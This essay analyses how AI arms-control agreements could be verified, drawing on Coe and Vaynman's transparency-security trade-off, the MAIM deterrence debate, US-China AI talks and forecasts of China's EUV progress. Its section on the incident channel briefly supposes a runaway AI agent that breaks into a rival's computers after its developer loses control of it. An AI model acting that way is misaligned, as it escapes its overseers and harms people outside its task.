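Coe and Vaynman model two states, one that could secretly arm and one that watches it. The watching state can respond to arming with war, sanctions or new weapons of its own, all of which are costly. Alternatively, it can offer concessions in return for a promise not to arm. The other state will keep that promise only if cheating doesn't pay. Leaving out a small discount for future benefits, this requires:

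[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds
- τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not succeeded
- S is the value that the deal saves by avoiding conflict
- G is how much better off the cheater is if it arms than if it is caught
- k is the cost of trying

Suppose the two states are dividing something worth 100. A conflict would leave the watching state with 40 and the other with 50, and waste 10. If the other state armed in secret, it would get 80. Each attempt to do so uses up 1 and works 20% of the time. S is then 10 and G is 30, so the right-hand side is 5. The left-hand side reaches 5 when the chance of detection is 37.5%. If satellites and spies already provide that chance, the states can make a deal without inspections.

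If satellites and spies provide only 20%, the state that could arm has to open itself to inspectors. But it can open only so far before the watching state would do better to break the deal and use what the inspectors learned. A deal is therefore possible only if:

least openness that reassures the rival ≤ most openness that the inspected state can bear

The table applies Coe and Vaynman's conditions to these invented numbers, on the assumption that in a conflict the inspected state loses whatever the watching state gains from inspections.

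| Watching state's gain per 10 points of extra detection | Least detection that reassures it | Most detection the other can bear | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 100% | Yes |
| 1 | 43% | 70% | Yes |
| 2 | 55% | 45% | No |

The values in the second column rise because inspections weaken the inspected state, which then has more to gain from arming. In the first row inspections expose nothing useful, and Coe and Vaynman show that a deal is then always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. They also show in an appendix that their main results hold when both states can arm.

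### Evidence from Iraq and two arms races

Coe and Vaynman argue that when Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, it no longer had weapons to hide and was protecting Saddam Hussein. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed spies in the inspection teams. Inspectors needed to search the palaces where he lived, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office that guarded him, which had also hidden the weapons programmes. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons.

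This conflicts with the view that Iraq was deliberately vague to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman rely on the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for that view. He cites captured recordings in which Saddam and his officials discuss whether inspections would endanger the regime. The recordings are good evidence that Saddam feared inspections, but he could also have been glad to leave Iran uncertain.

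Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, so spies could count them and the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscription gave countries a reserve of trained men, so limits on air and land forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to accept inspectors, and the Admiralty warned that they might discover stocks had fallen "to a dangerously low level". The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that if inspections revealed the "bareness of the cupboard", France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

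US-Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, which by then could count missile silos. Satellites surely helped, but the Soviets had also caught up in missile numbers by 1972, whereas a freeze in 1964 would have left them far behind.

The talks on intermediate-range missiles are a better test, because the states and weapons stayed the same while the inspection plan changed. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. In the second round it proposed inspecting only one production site, with a sensor that identified banned missiles without revealing the design of others. Soviet leaders concluded that their military's secrecy mostly hid incompetence, and they signed the treaty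 in 1987.

Even this case has another possible explanation, since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be willing to make a deal before anyone can seriously consider how to enforce it. Vaynman has since given politics a larger role. Her 2026 book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, argues that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible. The trade-off doesn't explain what makes states willing to make a deal, though it may explain why willing states fail to reach one.

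### What inspectors could learn about AI and chips

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) identify two properties that affect inspections of technologies with both civilian and military uses. Inspections have to be more intrusive if outsiders cannot easily tell the uses apart, and they expose more information if the technology is closely tied to the rest of the economy and the armed forces. AI has both problems, because shops and weapons laboratories use the same chips, and one data centre may hold many customers' work.

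| What inspectors would check | What else they might learn | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips at a site | Exact location, power supply and cooling | Choose targets |
| Work done in a training run | Model weights and training methods | Copy the model |
| Output of a fab | Yield, and which part is in shortest supply | Aim export controls at that part |
| Origin of chips and equipment | Suppliers and intermediaries | Cut them off |

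China would probably worry most about the last two rows. Private analysts already think that high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output. If inspectors counted the memory stacks, the United States would learn whether that was true and which controls would hurt most. Coe and Vaynman include sanctions among the ways a state can exploit what inspections reveal, so the trade-off can prevent a deal even when nobody is contemplating war.

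The United States has more to lose from what the second row describes, because its developers have the best models. A leak of weights would give a rival the model itself, whereas a leak about a warship's weak points would help a rival sink it.

Revealing a site's location does a state little harm when satellites have already found it. Like battleships, the largest data centres are fairly hard to hide, so states might be able to limit their number with few inspections. But some are built within months, and counting sites would not show how much computing power they held or what it was for.

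States could limit inspections to the places where they have least to hide. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran covered reactors and centrifuge plants thoroughly but provided no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. Coe and Vaynman defend this gap, arguing that access to the bases would have helped the United States choose targets and that Iran might have refused the whole deal if it had required such access. An AI agreement that followed this example would cover commercial data centres and leave out military ones, where a government might most want to cheat.

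### Better technology, and weakness as a secret

The most hopeful reply to Coe and Vaynman is that engineers can weaken the trade-off. The pass-or-fail checks described earlier would let inspectors detect more violations while learning less about everything else. In the table of invented numbers, cutting the exposure from 2 points to 1 makes an impossible deal possible, and the missile sensor of the 1980s did something similar. Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a third-party inspector or improving sensors that work from outside the country.

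Each of these has limits. A third party has to keep spies out, and the UN inspectors in Iraq reportedly failed to do so. Better sensors may not help if they also collect more of what a state wants to hide. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, which summarises a seminar by Vaynman, notes that the information used to monitor an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or targets.

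Technology helps least when a state wants to hide the very fact that inspectors are trying to establish. Britain was much more reluctant to show how few weapons it had than how it built them. If China had far fewer working chips than Washington feared, an accurate count would reveal this, and China might lose bargaining power because American officials would have less reason to think that their export controls were failing.

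A pass-or-fail check would partly solve this problem, because it would show that China was below a limit without showing how far below. But negotiators have to choose the limit first, and a state that readily accepts a low one reveals a lot about its capability. A high limit would hide China's weakness, but it would restrain only the United States.

States also hide their strengths so that rivals don't prepare for them. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore hard to interpret, and the US government misread Iraq's refusal.

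### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States that can't agree on inspections might try to restrain each other with threats, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

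"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), assumes that the first state to control superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could dominate all the others. Rivals would therefore try to stop the project early, first by secret sabotage, then by open cyberattacks, then by bombing data centres, and finally perhaps by threatening targets unrelated to AI. If every state expected this, none would try to get ahead alone. Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a project before it finishes, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

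Hendrycks's main example of a project to stop is one in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. He thinks such a project would produce superintelligence in months. The strategy also calls for states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections.

MAIM works only if each state can see what its rival is doing. Because it is a kind of unspoken agreement without inspections, the formula above gives a rough idea of how much each side would have to see. If a successful cheater got 99 out of 100 instead of 80, the chance of detection would have to rise from 37.5% to 85%.

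A false alarm could be just as dangerous as a miss. In the earlier example, if a government sabotaged every site with an unexplained power line, about two-thirds of those sites would be innocent.

### The critics of MAIM

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much. He adds that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and that intelligence agencies would have to watch many laboratories at once. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. R1 shows that agencies can miss a rival catching up, but a project that was about to dominate the world might need much more computing and be easier to detect.

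Finally, Arnold argues that spying on a project to measure its progress is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its methods. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly notes that weak security at AI companies would help rival governments monitor each other but would also let others steal the models. The trade-off between transparency and security therefore remains even in a scheme meant to work without inspections.

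MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds the MAIM plan circular, because states would use threats to win inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threats. It also argues that AI systems will take over research gradually, so there may be no clear moment to act. It favours setting limits earlier, at chip factories and large concentrations of computing power. MIRI wants a halt anyway, so it has less to lose from early limits. But early limits do have the advantage that outsiders can see a building going up much more easily than they can see what happens inside it.

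Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous with or without MAIM, and that poor visibility would make states panic in either case. They expect a fully automated research project to take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also think vague limits can deter, as they do for cyberattacks on the American power grid. In their view, states won't bother with verification unless threats give them a reason to.

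Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) didn't create the danger, but its threat of sabotage makes inspections harder to accept. A state that admitted inspectors would be showing its data centres to a rival that had said it might attack them, which is close to what Saddam Hussein feared. Attacks can also drive a programme into hiding, as happened in Iraq after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981.

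Other critics doubt that sabotage would work. MIRI notes that the Stuxnet worm probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, and expects attacks on AI projects to delay them at best. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether even a credible threat would deter anyone. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would still have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down.

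Protecting AI projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage could make a crisis worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile strikes.

RAND researchers have suggested relying less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make the United States harder to hurt, so that being first would matter less. This would reduce what a cheater could gain, and therefore how much rivals would need to see of each other's programmes. It would do little good if superintelligence proved as overwhelming as Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

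### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have so far agreed only on things that require almost no openness. At their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to four attendees cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, who was US national security adviser at the time, told the newspaper that Chinese officials see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". This is an American account of Chinese thinking, but it is what Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict of a country whose rival is looking for its bottlenecks.

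That November, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China's official summary of the meeting included the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China has never formally detailed its nuclear arsenal and was not becoming more open about it.

The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed AI with Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, five days before Xi and Trump met in Washington. The Ukrainian-language report *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026) says that the United States proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents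 that threaten national security.

After the summit, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would count or what information the two countries would share, according to the Greek-language report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

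Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, though it is unclear whether this counted as the exchange due that month. The next day Bessent announced their understanding on military AI. The Straits Times reported that he described it both as requiring human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes and as requiring it in any "major military operation". The first requirement would cover far more. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

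| Arrangement | What each side must reveal | Monitoring announced |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Nothing | None |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Nothing specific | None |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | That an incident has happened; details not settled | None |
| Military understanding, November 2026 | Nothing | None |

China conceded little in the military understanding, because it repeats China's earlier statements. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China called for weapons to stay under human control. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 extended that call to AI in general, and Xi repeated the point in Washington, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). The 2023 initiative also opposed the use of "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply chain, a clear reference to American export controls. A government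 that holds this view has little reason to show American inspectors its supply chain.

Checking compliance with the military understanding would be very difficult, even with inspectors. A commander could approve a machine's recommendation without reading it, or officers could show an inspector one version of the software and use another in wartime.

The planned US-China AI incident channel would require more disclosure, and could make the trade-off between disclosure and secrecy a practical problem. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He thinks both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. He adds that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected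 sensitive information.

A government that warned a rival about a runaway agent would reveal that the model exists, roughly what it can do and that its developer has lost control of it. If the model were secret, the government would be tempted to say nothing. But if the agent had broken into the rival's computers, the rival might notice anyway and learn that the government had failed to warn it. A channel for such warnings could therefore itself provide a little verification, though only of incidents that affect the rival.

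## Forecasting a secret programme

A government deciding whether to tighten export controls or negotiate limits needs to know how far its rival has got and when that rival will reach the next stage. A forecast can be wrong in all the ways an estimate of the present can, and also about how fast the work will go and what the rival will decide. In the 1960s, American analysts estimated the number of missile launchers the Soviets had already started to build to within a few per cent, but badly misjudged how many they would start next.

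Outsiders often don't know when a secret programme began, so they can't tell how fast it is moving. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from June 2026, dates the start of China's EUV work to either 2015, when a national industrial plan made it a goal, or 2021, when companies linked to Huawei took it up seriously. The global industry needed 23 years, from the founding of a research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's first 5 nm chips made with EUV in 2020. If China took as long, it would reach the same point in 2038 or 2044.

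The Shenzhen prototype suggests that a later start would mean an earlier finish, because China would have built the prototype in less time. Western firms took nine years, from 1997 to 2006, to ship the first demonstration machines, which the AI Futures Project considers roughly comparable to the prototype of early 2025. If China started in 2015, it took ten years, slightly longer than the West. If it started in 2021, it took only four. The last column of the table assumes that China covers the remaining 14 years of Western progress at the pace implied by each start date.

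| Start of China's effort | Start date plus 23 years | At China's pace so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2038 | about 2041 |
| 2021 | 2044 | about 2031 |

A late start therefore makes the forecast arrival later under one method and earlier under the other. The 2031 date is probably too optimistic, because Chinese engineers built the prototype partly from salvaged foreign parts, which can't supply a whole industry.

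Failures also tend to stay hidden. If a team spends five years on five versions of a mirror and announces only the one that worked, outsiders may think the mirror took a year. In December 2023 a shareholder of Shanghai Microelectronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest major lithography firm, wrote online that the company had developed a 28 nm machine. Someone quickly deleted the post, and outsiders still don't know whether the machine failed, never existed or was supposed to be secret.

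A state may time its announcements of success for when publicity is useful. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* links Chinese lithography announcements to the way the state funds research and to officials' wish to impress audiences at home and abroad. AI developers also hold models back, so forecasts based on the latest release may start from a model that is months out of date.

### Three methods and their weak points

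The simplest method is to extend a series of past milestones. SMEE, founded in 2002, had a prototype 90 nm machine by 2011. A forecaster who extended that progress would have expected sales within a few years, but SMEE has not sold the machine commercially since.

Milestones for a single component can be even more misleading. Asia Times, citing Chinese media, reports that a team at the Harbin Institute of Technology had an EUV source of about 100 watts by late 2025. That is about a fifth of the roughly 500 watts that commercial machines need, but it is a poor measure of China's progress towards mass production, because Harbin's method is hard to scale up and the light source is only one part of the machine.

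Analysts can also estimate a programme's progress from its inputs. ASML invested more than €6 billion in EUV research over 17 years. China's main chip fund has $48 billion to invest in its third phase, with lithography as an explicit target, so money is unlikely to be the limit. But progress depends on the scarcest input. Chinese firms supply less than 1% of the light-sensitive coatings for the main kinds of DUV machine and have barely begun research on coatings for EUV. They also lack practice with homegrown lithography machines. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared" to run one in its factory. According to CSIS, heavy state funding also often leads to duplicated work and keeps hopeless projects alive.

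The third method is to base the forecast on how long earlier programmes took. Those times include unplanned delays, which forecasters tend to leave out when they add up individual steps. The weakness of this method is that there are few earlier programmes to use. Only ASML has succeeded with EUV, while Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, never did. Forecasters who rely on ASML alone therefore assume that China will succeed.

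### What the EUV forecasts predict

Both dates in the Reuters report on Shenzhen are for working chips. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* says Beijing wants the prototype to produce them by 2028, and that people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. The Korea Herald called 2028 a target for mass production, which would be far more ambitious. In the same April 2026 article, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University said China was unlikely to develop a machine for high-volume manufacturing "within the next decade". But he also thought a one-off demonstration was possible, so he and Reuters' sources do not really disagree.

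Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, did not define the stage that he said in April 2025 was "many, many years" away. In December 2024, he had put China's chip industry 10 to 15 years behind the West, according to Techzine's *ASML expands in China, but Huawei emerges as EUV challenger*. If that lag applies to EUV, China would reach the West's 2024 level between 2034 and 2039. But the first commercial EUV chips date from 2019, so if the lag is constant, China would reach that stage between 2029 and 2034.

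Lianhe Zaobao's *瑞银：中国未来十年料难赶上ASML顶尖光刻技术* reported in September 2026 that the bank UBS thinks China is unlikely to have a viable alternative to ASML's EUV machines within ten years. That makes 2036 the earliest likely date. UBS also compares China's present technology to ASML's in 2004, 15 years before ASML began mass production. At the same pace, China would reach mass production in 2041. The Russian technology site CNews presented UBS's ten-year minimum as a prediction that China would bring out its machines in about ten years. UBS based its comparison on patents, particularly for light sources and lasers, which a secret project has good reason not to file.

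| Forecaster | What would have to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing's reported target | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| Reuters' sources | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Fouquet, April 2025 | Undefined | "Many, many years" |
| Ahn, April 2026 | High-volume manufacturing | Unlikely before 2036 |
| UBS, September 2026 | A viable alternative to ASML's machines | Unlikely before 2036 |
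| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale production of 5 nm chips | 2037–2044 |

These forecasts could all be right. ASML's EUV machines could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so China could make a working chip in 2030 and still have no mass production in 2040. Most of the pessimists reason from ASML's history, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. CNews relays a claim that UBS drew partly on reports of the secret project, which the AI Futures Project also used.

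Crowds of forecasters have expected faster progress than UBS and Ahn. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), participants gave a 45% chance that a Chinese organisation would make a machine able to process 90 wafers an hour before 2030. This conflicts with UBS and Ahn because such a machine would be fast enough for mass production. In September 2025, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that China would have domestic EUV equipment in June 2027. This disagreement may be smaller because, as the AI Futures Project points out, a single prototype might satisfy the question's wording.

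### Applying ASML's history

ASML took about 18 years to get from its 2001 prototype to commercial output in 2019. Suppose China needs between a third of that time and all of it, counting from early 2025:

2025 + 18/3 = 2031 and 2025 + 18 = 2043

The third is a guess about how much a follower can save, and the 18 years are also uncertain. The 2001 date comes from the Reuters report, which SemiWiki reproduces. But *Making EUV*, ASML's own history, says that the company assigned a small group to build a prototype in 2001 and that the group reached its goal in 2006. Both could be true if the earlier machine was a simpler laboratory device. The table shows how much the forecast depends on which machine the Shenzhen prototype resembles.

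| ASML machine that matches Shenzhen | ASML's time to commercial output | A third of that time | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prototype, 2001 | 18 years | 2031 | 2043 |
| First demonstration machines, 2006 | 13 years | 2029 | 2038 |
| First full prototype, 2010 | 9 years | 2028 | 2034 |

The AI Futures Project rejects the comparison with 2010 because the Shenzhen machine relies heavily on foreign parts. Outsiders have no performance figures for the machine, so they have little else to compare.

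China could succeed before the early date because it knows which approach worked. ASML tried xenon before it settled on tin droplets, and Chinese engineers can skip that step. They can also draw on former ASML employees and take apart older machines, and Chinese hackers have repeatedly broken into ASML. AI systems may also speed up the software and simulation work. ASML began with what it calls "modest resources", so some of its 18 years were due more to a small budget than to the difficulty of the problem.

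Even the late date could be too early, because followers sometimes take longer than the leader did, as the Soviets did when they copied IBM's System/360. China also has to replace Zeiss's mirrors and thousands of other parts, and it could run out of second-hand components. Nikon and Canon never succeeded, so the forecast should leave some probability that China never will. These precedents make success by 2031 look unlikely, and the late 2030s seem a better central guess than either end of the range.

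### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most of the EUV forecasts won't come due for years, but some older forecasts about Chinese chipmaking have.

| Forecast | What happened by late 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| March–November 2022: 3% chance that SMEE would list a new machine that year | It did not | Very small |
| Before August 2023: China could not yet make an advanced phone processor | Huawei sold a phone with a 7 nm processor from SMIC | Too low |
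| November 2024: 37% chance of a high-volume Chinese immersion DUV machine before 2026 | Reports of production began in July 2026 | Leaned the right way |
| March 2025: Huawei would start EUV trial production in 2025 and mass production in 2026 | Nobody confirmed either | Too high |
| September 2025: Huawei would make fewer AI chips in 2026 than in 2025 | Epoch AI expects nearly twice as many | Probably too low |

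The 3% and 37% come from two RAND Forecasting Initiative questions, *Will the Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment Co. list a new lithography machine* (2022) and *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024), respectively. The Brier score, a common measure for such forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Neither event happened, so the scores are 0.03² = 0.0009 and 0.37² ≈ 0.14. Lower is better. A forecaster who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25, and one who always answered 0% would have had a perfect score of 0. Two questions are too few to show whether the crowd can recognise a coming breakthrough.

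The claim about Huawei's EUV machine circulated in Chinese media, and Techzine repeated the 2026 date for mass production. Tom's Hardware later noted that no primary source had confirmed the claim. Reuters' account of Shenzhen suggests that date was wrong by years, but Huawei was involved in a real EUV project, so dismissing the whole story would also have been a mistake.

The AI Futures Project's forecast also missed an important company. In June 2026 it described SMEE and Yuliangsheng, a firm in Huawei's network, as China's two major lithography firms. Less than six weeks later, Reuters reported that the three-year-old Shanghai Aishengna was leading production of immersion DUV machines, with staff from several top start-ups (cited in TrendForce, 2026). Careful researchers using public sources had therefore overlooked the firm closest to production, though this doesn't refute their forecast,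 which concerned large-scale production of 7 nm chips in the 2030s.

Even that production is small. IO+'s *China's own ASML* (2026) reports plans to make about five machines in 2026 and twenty in 2027, and describes them as less reliable than ASML's. China imported about 45 DUV machines a year from 2021 to 2024. UBS could therefore still be right that China needs two to five years to make immersion machines on a large scale. The most useful evidence would be how many wafers Chinese factories process with the Chinese machines, because a factory that can still buy from ASML has little reason to use an inferior machine for show.

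### How forecasts change the race

A forecast can help make itself true. If American officials expect China to have good machines soon, they may decide to cut off ASML's remaining sales while that would still hurt China. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would ban selling immersion DUV machines to five leading Chinese companies and servicing the ones they already own. These companies would then have to use Chinese machines, which would give their makers the factory experience they lack.

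ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, expects the law to speed up Chinese development, according to Global Times' *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. Fouquet made a milder argument in October 2026, saying in Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* that losing access to ASML's tools would give China "a lot more motivation" but leave it a very long way to go. ASML wants to keep selling to China, so both men have an interest in this view. The controls could also slow China down by depriving its engineers of machines to use and take apart. In that case, an alarming forecast that prompted the controls would later look like a false alarm, because the controls would have prevented what it predicted.

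According to RAND Forecasting Initiative, RAND planned to use its crowd's forecasts to help shape policy proposals, so the forecasts could influence the events they predicted. Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving one date if the MATCH Act passes and another if it does not. Researchers could later judge the forecast that applied to what Congress did.

Worst-case forecasts can also make both sides hurry. Suppose two countries would each finish a project in ten years, but each plans for the possibility that the other needs only six. If both speed up and finish in six, both forecasts come true, although they were wrong when they were made. The missile gap, for example, helped to justify a larger American missile force. According to American Affairs, competition with the United States in AI increasingly drives China's push for its own chipmaking tools. That fits the pattern, though it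 doesn't show that any particular forecast was responsible.

A government that always assumes the best about a rival might find itself as unprepared as Washington was in 1949. It would do better to ask analysts for a range of estimates with probabilities, and to prefer precautions that don't threaten the rival, such as better security at the government's own laboratories.

### A supervised shadow project

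An international halt to advanced AI development would make covert projects even harder to forecast. Open projects now show roughly what a developer can do with a given number of chips. If open projects stopped for ten years, inspectors would have little idea what a hidden project could have achieved by then. One proposed solution is a supervised "shadow" project. International authorities would give it only as many chips as they thought a covert project might have, and watch how far it got.

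There is a nuclear precedent from the 1960s, when the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public information. Within about three years they had a credible design, which suggested that physicists in many other countries could do the same. They did not have to build the bomb, but AI researchers would find it much harder to stop at the design, because they usually have to train a model to learn whether a method works.

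The shadow project's results would also be hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many chips to give it. The MIRI researcher's guess of 10,000 to 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents covers a fiftyfold range. The AI Futures Project's rule is that ten times less computing makes research six times slower, so the smallest project in that range would be about 21 times slower than the largest. A covert team might also use a different method or start from a stolen model. Inspectors would learn from a success that the feat was possible, but they would learn much less from a failure, just as America's rejection of calutrons was a poor guide to what Iraq would do with them.

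The strongest objection to the proposal is that the shadow project could create the danger that the halt was meant to prevent. If the authorities knew how to supervise such work safely, they would have less need for a halt. The shadow project's methods and model weights would be valuable to a real covert project, and other governments might suspect its hosts of using it to stay ahead. There might also be no covert project to keep up with, in which case the authorities would be taking these risks needlessly.

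The proposal has a precedent, since companies already pay hackers to attack their own systems. Decades of ignorance would also carry risks, because governments might panic over a weak project or ignore a strong one. A smaller version of the proposal would avoid some of the danger. Researchers could test new methods on small models, measure how much computing those methods saved, and stop well short of the forbidden scale. Inspectors would still have to guess which methods would work in larger models, but they could update their estimates from the results.
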